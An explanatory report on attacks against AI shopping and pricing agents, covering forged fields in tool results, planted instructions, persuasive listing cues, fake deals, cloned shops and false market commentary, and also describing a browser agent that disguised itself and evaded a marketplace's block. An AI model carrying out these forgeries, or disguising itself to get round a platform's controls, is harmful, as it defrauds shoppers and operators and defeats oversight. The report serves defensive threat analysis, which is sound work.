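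The attack exploits the way tools return results. A search tool might return each listing as a set of named fields. The marketplace fills in some of them, such as the star rating and the seller's name, while the seller writes others, such as the description. Quotation marks and braces show where each field begins and ends. Ordinary software applies strict rules to that punctuation, so whatever the seller types stays inside the description. A language model instead infers the structure from how the text looks. A seller can therefore write a description that appears to end halfway through, followed by what looks like another field or an entire extra listing with a five-star rating.

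In the researchers' shopping example, a planted review imitates a "Read More" button but carries the identifier of the page's real "Buy Now" button, so an agent that tries to read further places an order. Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission before clicking, but didn't specify which button it would click or why.

The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the forgeries succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of attempts on data in JSON, a common format for tool results, and in 33.3 to 100 percent on web pages. Forgeries with dollar signs in place of quotation marks still succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 38.8 percent of attempts on JSON, so removing a few suspicious characters from sellers' text would not stop the attack. Removing many of them made the attack much less successful, but the models then made more mistakes on ordinary tasks because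 genuine text also contains those characters.

The researchers also compared forged data with planted commands, using an agent based on GPT-5.2 that performed simulated tasks such as banking and handling email. The commands succeeded 0.2 percent of the time and the forged data 49.1 percent. The 935 commands came from an existing set of tests, so model developers had had time to prepare for similar attacks, while the 108 forgeries were new. New commands might succeed more often. The comparison still shows that protection against familiar commands does little to stop forged data.

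Filters that look for commands miss these forgeries, which contain none. One such filter flagged 326 of the 935 planted commands and none of the 108 forgeries. Another type of filter, which checks whether the agent's actions still match the user's request, let 94 of the forgeries through because the actions did match. An agent told to buy the best-rated kettle is still following the request when it buys a kettle with a forged rating. The filter referred the other 14 cases to a human reviewer, but gave the right reason in only one.

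ChatGPT's Atlas browser resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that an outsider can't predict. Adding random tags to field names in the simulation cut the attacks' success rate from 49.1 to 28.7 percent. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a bank history. The shopping agent also reads its ten listings as a list, so a forged eleventh listing might get past random tags. Strictly tracking which data came from outsiders stopped every attack in the simulation, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

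These were demonstrations, and The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the technique in a real attack. Woohyuk Choi, one of the researchers, told the outlet that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack works, but that his team had not heard of any fix.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses "data injection" more broadly, for any malicious data that contains no explicit instruction. That would include the false claim that a 1.2-litre kettle holds 1.7 litres. Random tags and better field boundaries wouldn't help with that claim, because the seller has put it in its own product description, where the agent would look for the capacity.

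### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues made the broadest count, searching about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

About a tenth of these, 1,521, were meant to improve someone's reputation. They included 1,040 that promoted content or products, 542 that told models to cite a particular source and 502 that demanded positive reviews, with some counted in more than one category. Nearly all the citation demands came from one site. Most of the remaining instructions were for purposes such as making data-collecting programs produce useless output, protecting personal information or exposing bots. Only 13 were meant to steal data. Shopping was among the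 topics with elevated rates of planted instructions, even on fairly popular sites.

The true number is certainly higher. The researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases, many of them variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. A polite request for an assistant to remember a company contains no such phrase, so the search would probably have missed most of the prompts Microsoft found. The archive also leaves out pages behind logins and can miss instructions that sites show only to AI agents.

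Google searched several editions of the same archive and published its findings on 23 April 2026, according to Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*. Its researchers matched known phrases, had Gemini classify the results and checked them by hand. They found that some businesses were trying to get assistants to promote their business, and that one of the more elaborate prompts appeared to come from an automated SEO tool. Most of the harmful attempts were unsophisticated.

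Google also reported that malicious instructions rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no absolute numbers. That category covers data theft and destruction. Google counts promotional instructions separately, so the 32 percent doesn't measure how quickly sellers are taking up the practice.

A web-wide average is a poor guide to the shopping agent's exposure, because the agent mostly reads pages written by people who want a sale, but it can serve as a baseline. If the agent reads ten listings for each of its 10,000 monthly purchases, fewer than one of those 100,000 listings would contain a planted instruction at Common Crawl's rate. If the operator runs a similar phrase search on the listings its agent reads and finds dozens of planted instructions, sellers have probably started targeting the agent.

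## Persuasive wording and false product data

A seller can change what a shopping agent buys without planting any instructions, by adding a persuasive phrase, restating a fact in a more flattering form, inventing a rating or copying another company's shop. A phrase search for planted commands would not detect these tactics.

### Measuring a phrase in money

A cue is a phrase in a listing, such as "best-seller", that changes how often an agent picks the product. To measure a cue, researchers can show an agent two matching products, add the cue to one and count how often the agent picks it. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit from October 2026, then raises the price of the product with the cue until the agent picks it only half the time. The premium at that point is the cue's price-equivalent.

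Suppose two kettles cost $100 each and have the same specifications and ratings, but one listing adds that the kettle is a best-seller. At equal prices, the agent picks that kettle every time. A researcher then offers it at $102, $104, $106, $108, $112, $118 and $126, while the other kettle stays at $100. The agent picks the best-seller in 60 percent of trials at $112 and 30 percent at $118. Linear interpolation between these two results puts the 50 percent point at $114, so the price-equivalent of the best-seller cue is $14, or 14 percent of the original price.

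Formally, let g be the premium as a share of the ordinary price, and let S(g) be the share of trials in which the agent picks the product with the cue at that premium. The price-equivalent is then

PE = inf { g ≥ 0 : S(g) ≤ ½ }

or the smallest premium at which the product's share falls to one half. S(g) averages four arrangements in equal proportion, because the cue can be on either product and that product can appear first or second. Without this balancing, an agent's habit of picking the first product could pass for an effect of the cue.

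The result applies to one model, one prompt and one set of products, and it doesn't measure what a customer would willingly pay. The method also can't give an exact price-equivalent for some cues. If a cue makes the agent avoid a product even at equal prices, the method can only show that the cue's price-equivalent is zero or less. If the agent still prefers the product at the highest premium tested, the method gives only a minimum.

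### Why equally popular cues can differ in strength

The audit covers 113,472 trials with seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. The fullest results are for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. On a $100 product, its price-equivalents were:

| Cue | Wording in the listing | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak social proof | "A popular choice." | $0.70 | $1.10 |
| Moderate social proof | "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | $1.30 | $1.80 |
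| Strong social proof | "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | $12.90 | $15.00 |
| Very strong social proof | "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | $21.40 | $21.40 |
| Authority | "Recommended by audio experts." (reworded for coffee machines) | $19.80 | $21.60 |
| Scarcity | "Only a few left in stock." | $1.60 | $1.50 |
| Gain or loss framing | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | $22.30 | Over $26 |

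In the headphone tests, GPT-4o picked the product with the cue at least 95 percent of the time at equal prices under six different conditions. The price-equivalents for those conditions ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, a difference in strength that an auditor who looked only at choice rates would have missed. A choice rate can't go above 100 percent, so once a cue leads the agent to pick the product in almost every trial, a stronger cue can barely raise the rate. Even when the cue was a neutral factual sentence, GPT-4o picked that product in nearly every trial, probably because almost anything can break a tie between two matching products. It stopped picking the product at a premium of about 2 percent.

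Ranking cues by choice rate can also put them in the wrong order. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the product with the scarcity claim 95 percent of the time and the one with the favourable framing 72 percent. But on a $100 product, the scarcity claim was worth $1.60 and the framing $22.30, so a seller who wants to charge more would choose the framing.

A high price-equivalent doesn't prove that a cue has fooled the agent. If 10,000 customers chose a kettle, that is some evidence that it is good, and paying a little more for it may be sensible. The researchers treated every cue as true and measured the combined effect of its information and wording. The framing result is easier to interpret because "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" describe the same record, so the customer pays the premium without learning anything extra. For the other cues, an operator would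 need the test described earlier, which shows whether the agent still pays more when the phrase is false.

Rescaling a star rating or restating a percentage as a fraction had almost no effect on GPT-4o's choices. The sentence about audio experts had an effect of only 1.9 percent when used for a coffee machine, so its influence depended on whether the experts were relevant to the product.

A seller can use a cue to charge a higher price instead of making more sales. The seller of the $40 kettle makes about 40 sales a month without any cue. If the strong social-proof result for two headphones also held for a shelf of ten kettles, the seller could add the cue, charge about $5 more and still make 40 sales. That would add about $206 a month to its revenue, roughly twice what it gained earlier by rewording its title at the old price.

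### Differences between models

The same cue can affect one model much more than another. Strong social proof had a price-equivalent of 12.9 percent on GPT-4o but 1.8 percent on Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet avoided the product with the scarcity claim, picking it in only 19 percent of trials at equal prices.

Part of the difference comes from how strongly price affects each model's choices. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing products with strong social proof even at more than double the price. But it also bought the more expensive of two identical products 44 percent of the time when their prices differed by 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o. An operator therefore needs to test a model without any cue before attributing a high price-equivalent to the wording.

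Product order also affected the choice. GPT-4o picked the first of the two products in 56.3 percent of trials overall, and in about 65 percent when the cue was weak. The researchers expressed this advantage as a price difference, as they had for the cues. First place was worth at most 3.2 percent on the models that were most sensitive to price, 14 percent on GPT-4o mini and more than 80 percent on the two models that were largely insensitive to price. The marketplace controls the order, so a seller may have to pay for first place.

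The researchers ran all the tests on one more model, Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When prices were equal, several cues again led the model to favor the option with the cue in every trial. The cues' success rates differed once the prices changed, so the ceiling at equal prices doesn't depend on how a model gives its answer.

The audit's exact percentages are less reliable than its rankings. Each category had only six pairs of products, and the price-equivalent of strong social proof on headphones ranged from 10 percent to more than 26 percent depending on the pair. Rewording the request to the agent changed the strongest results by up to about 8 points. The agent also chose between two complete product descriptions, whereas a real agent searches, reads reviews and compares many more listings.

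### Writing listings for language models

Generative engine optimization means writing content so that language models cite, recommend or select it more often. It is the successor to search engine optimization, and much of it is ordinary marketing. A seller might add missing specifications, which helps the agent, or try different phrases until one increases sales.

The audit suggests how much a seller could gain without lying. The researchers had a language model rewrite one product description 12 times, keeping its facts and cues the same. The price-equivalent ranged from 2.3 to 8 percent across the rewrites. Choosing the right cue mattered more. When the researchers scored nine cues and retested the best one, it was worth 13.3 points more than the average of the nine. A seller who compared only choice rates at equal prices couldn't have identified the best cue, because the strong cues would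 have tied.

Combining cues may increase the effect. When the researchers put social proof, authority and scarcity claims in the same listing, they found no sign that one cue cancelled or amplified another. The test was too small to rule out moderate interactions, but a seller could reasonably add the separate effects as a first estimate of the combined effect.

In an earlier experiment cited in the audit, changing only an item's title made a language model recommend the item more often, while the overall quality of the recommendations barely changed. An operator that tracks only average quality could miss a seller who has successfully optimised its listings.

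Sellers gain more from optimizing a listing if it appeals to several agents. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) reports tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company. When one agent chose a product, at least one other agent also chose it 73 percent of the time. That overlap could reflect good products that every agent should recommend, and more specific requests changed some of the choices. The price-equivalents also show that a phrase that works on one model can have little effect on another, so sellers probably still have to test each major agent separately.

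Sellers whose rivals already optimise may feel they have to follow, and some will leave the writing to selling agents.

### Deals that are too good to be true

A dishonest seller can falsify the product data itself. In November 2026, Slobodan Manic of the publication No Hacks described in Search Engine Journal sending nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to buy Christmas presents 6,156 times. The models chose from sets of ten invented listings, in the format Shopify, an online shop provider, uses to send products to AI agents. They could search, ask the customer a question and buy.

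On 3,240 of the trips, one listing was an obvious fake. It had a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews, and its price was a fifth to a quarter of what the others charged. One fake candle cost $6, for example, when the real ones cost $24 to $40. The models bought the fake on 37 percent of these trips, but the rate varied widely:

| Company | Top model | Middle model | Fast, cheap model |
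|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus, 0% | Claude Sonnet, 57% | Claude Haiku, 60% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 16% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol, 22% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 48% | GPT-6 Luna, 39% |

Each company's top model did best, but the middle models from Google and OpenAI bought the fake more often than those companies' cheaper models. An operator therefore can't assume that moving up one tier will help. If fakes like this appeared on 100 of the shopping agent's 10,000 monthly shelves, the agent would make between 0 and 60 bad purchases a month at these rates, depending on the model.

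The models wrote that a deal looked suspicious 315 times and still bought the fake in 137 of those cases. The true number of doubts may be higher because some models don't show their reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet wrote that the low price might be a trap but that nothing else in the data pointed to one, and then bought the product. Across the 315 cases, the models asked the customer only ten questions, all about slipper sizes.

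The order of the listings and the wording of the request both affected how often the models bought the fake. They bought it 65 percent of the time when it came first and 34 percent when it came anywhere else. They bought it 19 percent of the time when the customer stated no preference, 40 percent when the customer wanted the very best and 53 percent when the customer wanted the best value. A well-meaning operator that adds "find the best value" to every request could make its agent easier to cheat.

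*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking up product details carried an artificial cost. A clearer instruction to save money helps if the prices are real, but in Manic's test it drew agents towards a false price.

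Manic's test shows that the models accepted implausible data, but the fake listing combined a perfect rating, a huge number of reviews and a very low price, so the test can't show which of these persuaded them. Without the fake, a listing with 4.9 stars won 78 percent of purchases and one with a genuinely lower price won 16 percent, which suggests that the rating accounted for much of the fake's appeal. Manic tested the models directly, with invented shops, so the result isn't a fraud rate for consumer apps such as ChatGPT, which may run their own checks.

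Another listing on every shelf contained a note, hidden from human shoppers, that told AI agents to choose it. That listing won 14 times in 6,156 trips, each time with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. By Manic's description, the shelf had no plain listing for comparison. Eight of the ten listings each differed in one respect, such as a higher rating, an award or a more detailed description, and the other two were the fake deal and the listing with the note. A plain listing might also have won almost nothing on a shelf where a rival had 4.9 stars. Even the listing with an award won only 25 of the 2,915 purchases made without the fake. The results therefore show that the note seldom overcame better product data, but not whether it improved an ordinary listing's chances.

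Invented facts can also work in a negotiation. Microsoft researchers found that agents bargaining over coffee beans often resisted aggressive demands for a low price, but accepted the same price when the other side cited a made-up "Geneva Coffee Convention". The researchers suspect that absurd claims like this work because safety training focuses on more familiar threats.

### Cloned shops

A fraudster can set up a fake site with a real shop's logo, pictures and product descriptions, then take payment for goods and never send them. Most of the product data on the site may be accurate because it comes from the real shop. The false information is the seller's identity, so an agent that carefully checks a product's specifications would find nothing wrong.

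CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, from November 2026, cites Microsoft research finding that AI has cut the time needed to set up a fraudulent shop from days or weeks to minutes. Spokeo, a data company, told CBS that by 15 November it had found 65 shops imitating 60 brands, including Converse and L.L. Bean.

CBS also reports a test by Podqi, a firm that looks for intellectual property infringement. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy particular brands. When it asked about the streetwear brand Stussy, Perplexity recommended a fake shop whose web address put "us-" before the brand's name. Perplexity called it the official website and the best place to start for authentic items.

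According to CBS, more than 18 percent of the assistants' answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* gives a lower figure from Podqi, nearly 9 percent of 6,795 answers. The higher figure may include sites that an assistant consulted but did not show the user, but neither report explains the difference.

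The lower figure also covers more than fraud. Podqi flagged 718 of the 4,437 websites it examined, and 367 of those were inactive. An inactive site can't take a customer's money, although a fraudster may later register its address. Podqi sells protection against this kind of imitation, so it has an interest in a high count.

More troublingly, Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 57 percent of the answers showing a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, while only 9 percent warned against it. Using the lower figure for how often risky sites appeared, about one answer in 20 recommended one. Risky sites appeared in 4 percent of Gemini's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 15 percent of Perplexity's.

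Assistants seem most vulnerable when a brand has no genuine shop. Daily Pakistan reports that 16 percent of answers to questions about international delivery and national websites included risky sites, and that some of the brands had no official shop in the country concerned. TechSpot's *PSA* describes a similar case in Britain. The shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and lost its website when the clothing chain Next absorbed it. Customers kept looking for the brand, and ChatGPT gave links to cloned shops, some with discounts of up to 80 percent.

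Ask Silver, the scam-checking service that found those links, suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the model by getting false material into the data it relies on. OpenAI said it had removed the sites from ChatGPT's search index. If that solved the problem, ChatGPT was probably finding the clones through ordinary search, and the fraudsters didn't need to influence its training.

Fraudsters don't need to copy a famous brand either. *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, an article by Squire for the security company F-Secure, describes an invented boutique whose elderly owner was supposedly retiring and selling her knitwear at 70 percent off. The boutique got past both a news publisher's advertising checks and an AI shopping tool. A check for copied brands would have found nothing, because there was no genuine shop to compare it against.

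In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online*, a writer describes losing $150 after a false recommendation led to the purchase of a swimsuit from a fake shop. This is one person's account, so it doesn't indicate how often such losses happen.

The shopping agent in the running example buys from listings on a single marketplace, which can check its sellers. If the operator lets the agent search the wider web for a better price, the agent has to decide which shops are real.

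### False signals for pricing agents

The attacks described so far target agents that buy. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) study attacks on pricing agents, which set a seller's prices. The attacker is a rival firm that can edit part of the market information the agent reads, but not its instructions. It might do this through a company that formats price data or supplies market commentary to both firms. Lee and Park don't claim that anyone is doing this today.

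The tests covered three kinds of edit. The attacker could write prices in a different format ("147 cents" instead of "1.47"), list the competing firms in another order, or add a sentence such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." None of these edits specified a price for the agent to charge.

Lee and Park tested nine open models and three commercial ones in simulated markets. Two or three firms, each with costs of $1 a unit, set prices at the same time for 300 rounds. A firm's sales depended on every firm's price according to this formula:

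qᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

Here pᵢ is the firm's own price, and the sum covers all the firms. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The researchers then placed the firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds on a scale:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means the firms earn what they would under normal competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly. With two firms, the formulas give a competitive price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. Profit is zero at about −1.95, and below that the firms lose money.

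The sentence about a stagnating market had the largest effect. In a market of two firms using GPT-4o, it lowered the value from 0.61 to −1.88, which left almost no profit. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the value fell from 0.72 to −0.41. With Gemma-9B, a small open model, it fell from −0.15 to −3.84, and the firms lost about as much in each round as they would normally have earned. Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen models, the effect was 0.72 points on the smallest, 1.39 on the next size up and 0.35 on the largest.

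Lee and Park also inserted neutral sentences in the same place, to check whether adding any sentence would disturb the models. No neutral sentence had a statistically clear effect by itself in any of the three models tested, while the stagnating sentence did in all three. The meaning of the stagnating sentence therefore seems to explain most of the fall.

It's less clear that a rival would profit from this attack. When the target cut its price, the other firm's price fell 83 to 99 percent as much, so the rival would probably have lost money too. The attack makes more sense for a firm that can survive a price war longer, or for a large buyer that wants lower prices.

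Edits that raise prices would suit a rival better. With Llama-8B, rewriting the numbers raised the value from −1.19 to an average of 0.09, which would benefit both firms. But in a separate set of runs, the same model scored 0.79 with no attack. The two baselines differ by more than the apparent effect of rewriting the numbers, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The stagnating sentence produced very low values in both sets.

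Deleting the commentary before the agent read it worked better than limiting the agent's prices. With GPT-4o, deletion raised the value from −1.88 to 0.08. Barring the agent from pricing below cost or changing its price by more than 15 percent at a time raised the value only to −1.60, because an agent can obey those limits and still earn almost nothing.

Deleting the commentary was safe in the simulation because demand never changed and the agent already had the figures it needed. A firm selling kettles might want its pricing agent to know that demand is falling. It can keep the commentary and compare it with its own sales, and it should find out whether the supplier of the commentary also works for a rival.

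## Pressure from customers, rivals and platforms

Some parties deal with an AI agent directly, so they don't need to plant text for it to find. Customers can argue with it, rivals can open accounts and question it, and the marketplace where it shops can block it. Filters on listings and web pages don't prevent any of this.

### Customers who talk a shop into losses

In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending machine shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, as Willison describes in *Project Vend*. They named the model Claudius and told it to make a profit and to stock popular products from wholesalers. They also warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers over Slack.

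Claudius, the AI model that sold products in an Anthropic experiment, lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the experiment's second phase, recalls that mischievous employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In its report on the first phase, Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius", although the model had been good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. Anthropic expected a better set-up and better models to fix most of the failures.

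An AI agent that runs a shop has to refuse some customer requests, but developers train assistants to help whoever is talking to them. Labels that separate a user's words from outside text don't help here, because the request for a discount does come from the user. The customer may also be telling the truth, so an agent that refused every refund would be hard to cheat but would also turn away people whose goods arrived broken.

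For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and opened shops in New York and London, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It also gave Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, software to keep customer records. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. According to a secondhand summary, CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*, discounts fell by roughly 80 percent after Anthropic added a "CEO" layer above the shopkeeper.

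Claudius could still be manipulated, however, and The Decoder notes that it continued to make legal errors. A profitable shop may just be charging enough to cover what it gives away, and a customer who can't get a discount can ask for a refund or store credit instead. Anthropic kept changing the set-up, with no clean break between the phases, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models. The customers were staff at an AI company who enjoyed testing the shopkeeper, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how often ordinary shoppers would try to manipulate it.

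In the threat model, customers put the operator's own money at risk, and a loss is any discount, refund or credit that the operator's policy doesn't allow. Suppose the shopping agent's operator earns $1 on each of 10,000 purchases a month and lets the agent approve refunds at the operator's expense. If customers talk the agent into undeserved $40 refunds on 1 percent of purchases, the operator loses $4,000 of the $10,000 it earns that month. The map already lists customers who want refunds they aren't owed, and the operator should add that they can learn tricks from one another online. A spending limit outside the model's control would cap the total loss, but the agent would still have to decide which customers to believe.

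### Rivals who copy the model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. A rival can use the same method on a model it doesn't own, without seeing the model's code or internal settings.

The rival first chooses the skills it wants, such as writing software or comparing products, and prepares many questions that require them. It sends the questions to the stronger model, saves the answers, and discards any that are wrong or badly written. It then trains its own model to produce the remaining answers, tests the copy, and prepares more questions on the tasks the copy still does badly.

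In a common form of the training step, the rival adjusts its model to reduce this quantity:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of N questions, yᵢ is the stronger model's answer, and p is the probability that the copy would give the same answer. An answer adds about 2.3 to the sum if the copy gives it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5. As L falls, the copy becomes more likely to answer as the stronger model would.

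Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. It alleged that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. All three developers are based in China, where Anthropic prohibits the use of its services (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month in a memo to a US House committee.

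AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges in Anthropic's total to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of this traffic concerned coding and tool use, while DeepSeek's concerned reasoning. The figures are allegations by Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

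Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. A kettle purchase takes about four exchanges with the model, so one honest business using the shopping agent for 10,000 purchases a month would generate 40,000 exchanges. In four months, it would pass the total alleged against DeepSeek.

A limit on each account's use would therefore stop the shopping agent long before it stopped the average account in Anthropic's complaint. The provider also can't identify a copier from the questions alone. A firm deciding which model to buy might send thousands of similar coding problems to several models, and so might a researcher testing for safety. These customers differ from a copier in what they do with the answers, which the provider can't see.

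Providers can look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or one long list of questions split among many accounts. Copiers can make those patterns harder to find. AI Productivity says the accused developers used commercial proxy services, which route requests through large numbers of accounts. Closing a proxy's accounts would also cut off any ordinary customers it serves.

The asset at risk from a rival is the work that went into the system's behaviour. To copy the shopping agent, a rival could pose as a customer, ask for thousands of recommendations without buying anything, and record which products the agent chose and why. The threat model needs to include a rival who has the access of an ordinary customer and a budget that covers the price of the queries.

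A seller could also use a copy to test hundreds of versions of a listing in an afternoon, instead of waiting for sales figures, and publish only the best one. This could cost customers money even if the rival never opened a competing service.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Marketplaces have a different kind of power because they can refuse to let an AI agent shop there. Since 2025, Amazon has been trying to keep out Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has a built-in assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders.

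In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, gave Amazon's version of how the dispute began. He said that in November 2024 Perplexity had placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and had agreed to stop. By his account, Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet assistant in its store in August 2025, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block. Kaba demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and stop evading Amazon's controls. Amazon sued in November 2025.

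A browser identifies itself with a user-agent string, a short piece of text that it sends with each page request. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise its assistant and block it. An agent that identifies itself honestly is easy for a marketplace to exclude, which puts its developer at a commercial disadvantage.

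Security is Amazon's strongest argument. Kaba cited published reports that a single click could make Comet's assistant steal data, and that the assistant would follow a phishing email to a malicious site and ask its user for bank details. He also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon can't easily manage the risk from an agent it can't recognise. Identification would solve only part of the problem, because an agent that identifies itself is just as likely to follow a planted instruction.

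IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed privacy class action that Comet users filed against Perplexity on 27 November 2026. The plaintiffs allege that after users switched off access to their browsing history, Comet kept sending Perplexity the addresses of pages they visited. No court has ruled on the claim.

Perplexity says Amazon sued to block Comet to protect its advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's ads, The Indian Express reports in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In its appeal, Perplexity added that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

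Kaba argued in his letter that customers lose a carefully designed shopping experience, since Comet may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Those complaints may be fair, but the letter doesn't mention advertising, which gives Amazon a financial reason to keep people looking at its pages. An operator should expect a marketplace to object to its agent even if the agent is secure and shops well.

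The companies also disagree about who gets to choose the agent. Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" in a blog post that Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quoted. Amazon argues that the shop must have a say too, and has compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part. The comparison fits an agent that runs as a separate service better than one that a customer operates inside their own browser.

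### How the courts have ruled

Amazon's case relied at first on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against accessing computers without authorisation. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data while the case continued.

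Perplexity had asked the judge to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond. She refused because she had too little information to estimate Perplexity's losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The order never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold later that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

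On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to rule on how this law applies to AI agents. Unlike Chesney, the judges held that the user was the one entering Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken the law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith, who wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice". On 10 September the court declined Amazon's request to reconsider.

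Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, removed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

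The August ruling gives other operators only limited reassurance. It concerned a temporary order under computer-hacking laws and treated the user as the one entering the site. A court might view an agent differently if it logs in from its operator's own servers with no customer at the keyboard. The ruling also didn't require Amazon to admit anyone.

In September, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent was violating terms that Amazon's customers had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

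### Amazon's own buying agent

Amazon also sends an agent to other companies' sites. Its Buy For Me feature lets customers order another shop's product in Amazon's app, and the agent completes the purchase on that shop's website. In early 2026, independent shop owners complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them, sometimes with wrong details or when the item was out of stock. Amazon said shops could opt out.

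Those shop owners had to ask Amazon to leave them out, even though Amazon wants other companies' agents to get its permission before using its own store. The owners' complaints also suggest that Amazon's shopping agent could harm a small shop by ordering, say, a kettle that the shop no longer sells. The shop would then have to cancel the order and deal with a disappointed customer it never sought.

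A platform puts the agent's ability to shop at risk because it can recognise and block the agent. The operator should add this power to the marketplace's entry on the map. If an agent buys everything from one marketplace, a block would end all its purchases and the operator's income from them. The entry should also include customers' accounts, because a marketplace could penalise a customer for letting an unauthorised agent log in.

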